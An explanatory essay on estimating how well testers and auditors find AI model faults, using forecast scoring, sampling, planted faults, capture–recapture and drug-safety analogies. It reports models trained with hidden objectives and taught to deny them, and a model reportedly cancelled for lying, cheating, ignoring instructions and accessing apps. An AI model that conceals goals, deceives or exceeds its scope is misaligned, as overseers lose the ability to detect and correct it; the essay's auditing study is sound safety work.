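The investigators should not know who raised the concern or which conversations caused it, so that they search equally hard everywhere. One way to do this is to give them several batches of conversations, some that worried the tester and some chosen at random, and have them spend the same time on each. This withholds useful information, such as the tester's description of what seemed odd. The investigators can read it afterwards and search again, but only the blind check should count towards the tester's record.

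A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the concern was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, three testers judge the same ten batches, two of which contain a fault.

| Tester | Probability given to the two faulty batches | Probability given to the eight harmless ones | Brier score |
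|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.65 |

Tester B's score is:

(2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.04

Tester C could truthfully claim to have worried about both faults, but C worried equally about everything else, so C's worries don't help locate faults. Tester A's worries don't either, although A has a realistic idea of how common faults are. Squaring the differences also discourages exaggeration, because people get the best average score by stating what they really believe.

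Ten cases are too few to judge a tester's forecasts. Even if a tester correctly gives 30 concerns a 20% chance each of being right, anywhere from two to ten could easily prove right.

### What selective follow-up hides

Busy teams check the strongest concerns first. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a misleading estimate of how many the tester misses. Suppose a tester reads 10,000 conversations with the following results, which nobody knows in full.

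| Tester's reaction | Conversations | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Strong concern | 100 | 30 |
| Weak concern | 400 | 40 |
| No concern | 9,500 | 95 |

If colleagues check only the strong concerns, they find just 30 of the 165 faults (18%). Checking the weak concerns would lead to more. But the tester had flagged all 30 and so seems to miss nothing, and the weak concerns seem worthless because nobody has ever confirmed one.

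Colleagues can correct this without reading everything. They could check all 100 strong concerns, a random 100 of the weak ones and a random 500 of the conversations that raised no concern. On average they would find 30, 10 and 5 faults. Each fault in the weak sample represents four, and each fault in the last sample represents 19:

30 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 19 = 165

The tester had some concern about 70 of these, or 42%. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the five faults in the last sample. If that sample had happened to contain two faults, the estimate would have been 65%, and if it had contained eleven, the estimate would have been 25%. But colleagues would at least know that the tester misses many faults.

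Drug safety researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later studies of 56 suspected side effects that other researchers had reported as new. They found none that confirmed a suspected effect and only one that found no link. In earlier work, they had followed up 63 published case reports. After almost six years, nobody had evaluated 52 of these in detail, and controlled studies supported three.

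The accuracy of those 63 reports depends on how one counts the 52. If they count as false alarms, 3 of 63 reports were right, or 5%. If they are excluded, 3 of 11 were right, or 27%. Neither is a fair estimate, since researchers presumably did not choose those 11 at random.

### Planting faults

Random samples also reveal only the faults that somebody recognises when reading the conversation. If the investigators overlook an unknown failure mode that the tester also missed, they don't count it, so nobody can calculate what share of such failures the tester caught.

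The most direct way around this is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. One supposed flaw was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others it had only read about.

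Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with it through the ordinary interface, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but the experiment suggests that skilled people may need more than conversation to identify a fault that a model conceals.

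Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, applied the idea on a larger scale, with an AI model as the investigator. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained each not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

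The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

The averages hide large differences between faults. Through conversation alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read conversations from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, it identified the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. A company that plants only one type of fault could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how well its testers find faults.

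Success also depended on how the researchers planted the fault. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

*AuditBench* also can't show how often an investigator would raise a false alarm. Every model had something to find, and nine wrong guesses weren't penalized if the tenth was right. A company that tests its own staff this way should include some unaltered models and count wrong guesses.

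The study also found that tools that produced good evidence did not always help, because the investigator sometimes failed to distinguish that evidence from noise or to turn it into the right hypothesis. This applies to people as much as to software, so an organisation should score detection and identification separately.

### Estimating how many failures remain

Another approach, capture–recapture, needs no planted faults. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed.

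Suppose two teams test a model independently. One finds 30 failure modes and the other 24, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24, which suggests that it finds about half of all failure modes. If its 30 are half of the total, the total is 60:

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 failures, so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the margin of error is wide, with a standard 95% interval for the total running from about 42, which would mean none remain, to 75.

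The calculation assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But real teams read the same papers, try the same popular prompts and notice the same obvious faults, so their findings overlap more than those of independent teams would. The table shows how this can produce the same counts when there are really 88 failure modes.

| | Failure modes | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
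|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Subtle | 72 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

The teams would still estimate 18 unseen failure modes, but there would be 46. Most of the faults that both teams find are obvious ones, and this overlap makes the teams look more thorough than they are.

Software engineers have met this problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software development does not fully satisfy its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A third team would help, since the dependence between two lists can't be estimated from those two lists alone.

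Estimates from two dependent sources can be badly wrong, as a recent application to AI shows. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. The experiment combined two kinds of activity log with a record of what had changed by the end of the task. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analysed (another 23 runs had to be excluded). With only the two activity logs, which an outage interrupted at the same time, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs.

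The failures can also go unnoticed. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no reason to doubt it.

People also have to decide which findings describe the same failure. If they had missed four of the 12 matches because the two teams described those failures differently, the overlap would be 8 and the estimated total 90. Even careful matching cannot account for failures that neither team had any chance of finding, such as the effects of using a chatbot for a year. An estimate of 18 unseen failures is therefore best read as probably at least 18 more of the kinds we know how to look for.

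### The chance that the next failure is new

A team may care less about the total than about whether further testing will turn up anything new. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on a similar problem as codebreakers in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of failures seen

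Suppose a team has confirmed 200 failures and sorted them into 45 kinds, 18 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 18/200, or 9%.

If the team set aside one of the 200 failures at random, there would be an 18 in 200 chance that it was the only example of its kind, and therefore new to someone who had seen only the other 199. If almost every kind has turned up repeatedly, the team has probably seen most of what its present methods can find.

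The estimate depends on how people collect and sort the failures. If 100 of the 200 are copies of one viral example, removing them doubles the estimate to 18%. Broad categories such as "bad advice" make new kinds of failure seem rarer than they are, because people count unfamiliar failures under familiar categories. The estimate also applies only while the model and its users stay much the same. It doesn't measure severity, and a 1% chance of a new way to encourage suicide matters far more than a 1% chance of a new spelling mistake.

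### What became of early reports about drugs

Drug regulators have decades of experience with informal warnings. A doctor sees something odd in a patient who has started a new medicine and writes to a journal or a regulator, often about a single case. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important side effects and found that the first alert was almost always such an anecdote. Regulators who ignored anecdotes would have learned of nearly all these side effects later. But because the study looked only at genuine side effects, it can't show how many anecdotes are false alarms.

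Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, had already examined that question by following up, after 18 years, first reports published in four leading medical journals in 1963. Venning judged 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports (74%) correct, but accepted 28 of those because their original evidence was convincing. Later work had verified only seven of the other 19 reports (37%). The remaining 12 could still be correct, since some of the reactions may have been too rare for anyone to report again.

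The features that made a report of a drug reaction convincing are also useful for AI. The best was rechallenge, in which the patient takes the drug again and the reaction returns. Developers can do much the same, without endangering a patient, by running a conversation repeatedly with a suspected change switched on and off. Reports were also more convincing when the reaction had a known mechanism or came immediately after the dose.

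Repeated cases were convincing if the event was rare. Five patients developed Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, after taking tetracycline that had deteriorated. The disorder and the use of deteriorated tetracycline were both so uncommon that five cases left little doubt about the link. Heart attacks are much more common, so a few among women on the contraceptive pill could easily have been a coincidence. It took seven years to verify the link between the pill and heart attacks, and 13 for doctors in general to accept it.

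Thai characters in an English answer are like the kidney disorder, because hardly anything except a system fault would produce them. A handful of reports should be enough to start looking for a bug. Worsening mood in a chatbot's users is more like the heart attacks, because many people become unhappy for other reasons. A hundred sincere reports might prove little without a comparison group. An organisation that waits for the same kind of proof in both cases will either investigate the Thai characters far too slowly or act too hastily on the reports about mood.

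Modern regulators dismiss most potential warnings quickly. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 1,201 that its staff reviewed in detail. They closed 894, passed 33 to the agency's safety committee, and kept the others under review or observation. National authorities sent the committee another 27. Of the 60 warnings the committee received, 26 led to new information for patients and doctors, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. Most of the 1,201 came from screening a database, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of doctors' hunches. But they show that a safety system can be worth running even if it closes about three-quarters of its potential warnings without further action.

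### Comparing complaints with the usual pattern

The database contains millions of reports, so regulators need a way to decide which to read first. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a simple one:

PRR = share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction / same share for all drugs in the database

A result counted as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and a statistical test suggested that the result was unlikely to be due to chance. These criteria produced 481 signals for 15 new drugs. Of these signals, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's illness and 17% needed further evaluation.

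An AI company could compare versions of a model in the same way. Suppose 20 of 400 complaints about a new version are about it forgetting instructions, compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about all versions. The ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. The company doesn't need to know how many people use each version, and the ratio won't rise merely because a popular version attracts more complaints of every kind.

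But the same feature can hide a fault. If 1,600 people then complain about the new version's colour scheme, forgotten instructions make up only 1% of its complaints and the ratio falls to about 1.2, although just as many people have the problem. The ratio also can't show how common a fault is without the number of users. Loke and colleagues add that anyone can quickly run hundreds of these comparisons, so some will look alarming by chance. A company also can't calculate a ratio for a fault until somebody has categorised it, so the method suits known types of failure better than unknown ones.

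### When to investigate and when to delay

Organisations can't wait for certainty before doing anything. A reasonable rule is to investigate when:

probability that the concern is right × avoidable loss > cost of looking

The avoidable loss is the harm the organisation could still prevent by finding the fault now. It should include harm to users, or the organisation will weigh its own costs against only part of the damage.

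Suppose 4% of a tester's alarms are correct, as was the case for Belgian doctors who felt uneasy about children who didn't seem seriously ill. If an investigation costs £5,000 and a real fault would do £1 million of avoidable harm, checking an alarm prevents up to 0.04 × £1,000,000 = £40,000 of harm on average. It is therefore worth checking even though 24 out of 25 alarms are false, and would be worth checking if the probability of a real fault were anything above £5,000 / £1,000,000, or 0.5%.

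Delaying the release has a higher threshold because it costs more. If a delay long enough to fix the fault costs £200,000, the threshold is £200,000 / £1,000,000, or 20%. A 4% alarm is well below that, so the same concern can justify an investigation but not a delay.

An investigation can close the gap. Suppose the team's test detects 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 7.5% of harmless models, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. The odds before the test are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24:

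1/24 × 12 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 equal a probability of 33%, which is enough to justify a delay. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.4%, and the company can release the model with much less worry.

The simple rule leaves out the cost of needless delays, so this calculation covers the whole policy. Investigating 100 such alarms would cost £500,000 and flag about 3.6 of the four real faults and 7.2 of the 96 harmless models. Delaying the flagged releases would cost £2.16 million and prevent £3.6 million of harm, leaving a net benefit of £940,000 after the cost of the investigations. Delaying all 100 releases without investigating would cost £20 million and prevent £4 million of harm.

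These figures are invented, and real losses are much harder to estimate. The avoidable loss also depends on whether the company can undo the release. If it can restore the previous version within a day, waiting for more evidence may do little harm. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies people have downloaded. In that case, the same 4% alarm might justify delaying the release.

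### Acting on test results

OpenAI canceled GPT‑6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of scope and honest reporting. Those results made the decision easier to defend than one based on unease would have been. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be much better than GPT‑6 Astra at working without human help, but in internal tests it reportedly also ignored instructions. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company concluded the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

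Formal alignment tests had measured the problem, so managers who doubted the result could ask to see the failures or repeat the tests. The delay may also have hurt OpenAI less than usual, because it already had a strong model on the market, GPT‑6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in September.

### Whether a feeling should block a release

There are good reasons not to give testers' feelings that power. Feelings can reflect bias. A tester may sincerely believe that a model sounds unreliable because it uses an unfamiliar dialect. Feelings can also reflect taste, and a company's users shouldn't have to wait for a model because a few testers dislike its humor. Nobody can inspect a feeling, so someone who wants to stop a rival team's model could pretend to have a bad feeling about it. A senior person's doubts could also spread through a group that had none.

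Measurements have these problems too. User ratings also express taste, and managers can choose which tests to emphasise. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI concluded that it needed to be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing. Still, people can repeat a measurement and argue about how it works, so the objection has some force.

Blind checks and dated records can address much of the worry that a tester's concern reflects bias, taste, social pressure or tactics. If a tester is uneasy because of the dialect of an AI system's replies, the unease should disappear when a colleague rewrites them in a standard dialect. Asking what harm the tester expects helps to separate concern from taste. Testers are harder to sway if they write down the probability that a concern is real before anyone discusses it. When these estimates are scored against what happens, someone who repeatedly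 raises false alarms for tactical reasons will build up a poor score. These methods take time, and a new team has no past scores to consult.

Endless delay is the most serious practical objection. Suppose 20 testers each have a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless model. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A company that gave every tester a veto would hardly ever release anything. Requiring several testers to object before blocking a release would reduce false alarms, but it would also mean overruling a tester who was the only one to notice a subtle problem.

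A better compromise would be to let a single tester's concern delay the release for a few days of investigation, after which a named manager must decide whether to release the system. If the investigation finds nothing, the release should normally go ahead, with closer monitoring and a quick way to restore the old version. The manager should be more willing to extend the delay if the possible harm is severe and irreversible, if several testers reached the same view independently, or if the tester who objected has a good record of spotting similar faults. Somebody should record the reasons for each decision and check the outcome later, even when the release went ahead without trouble.
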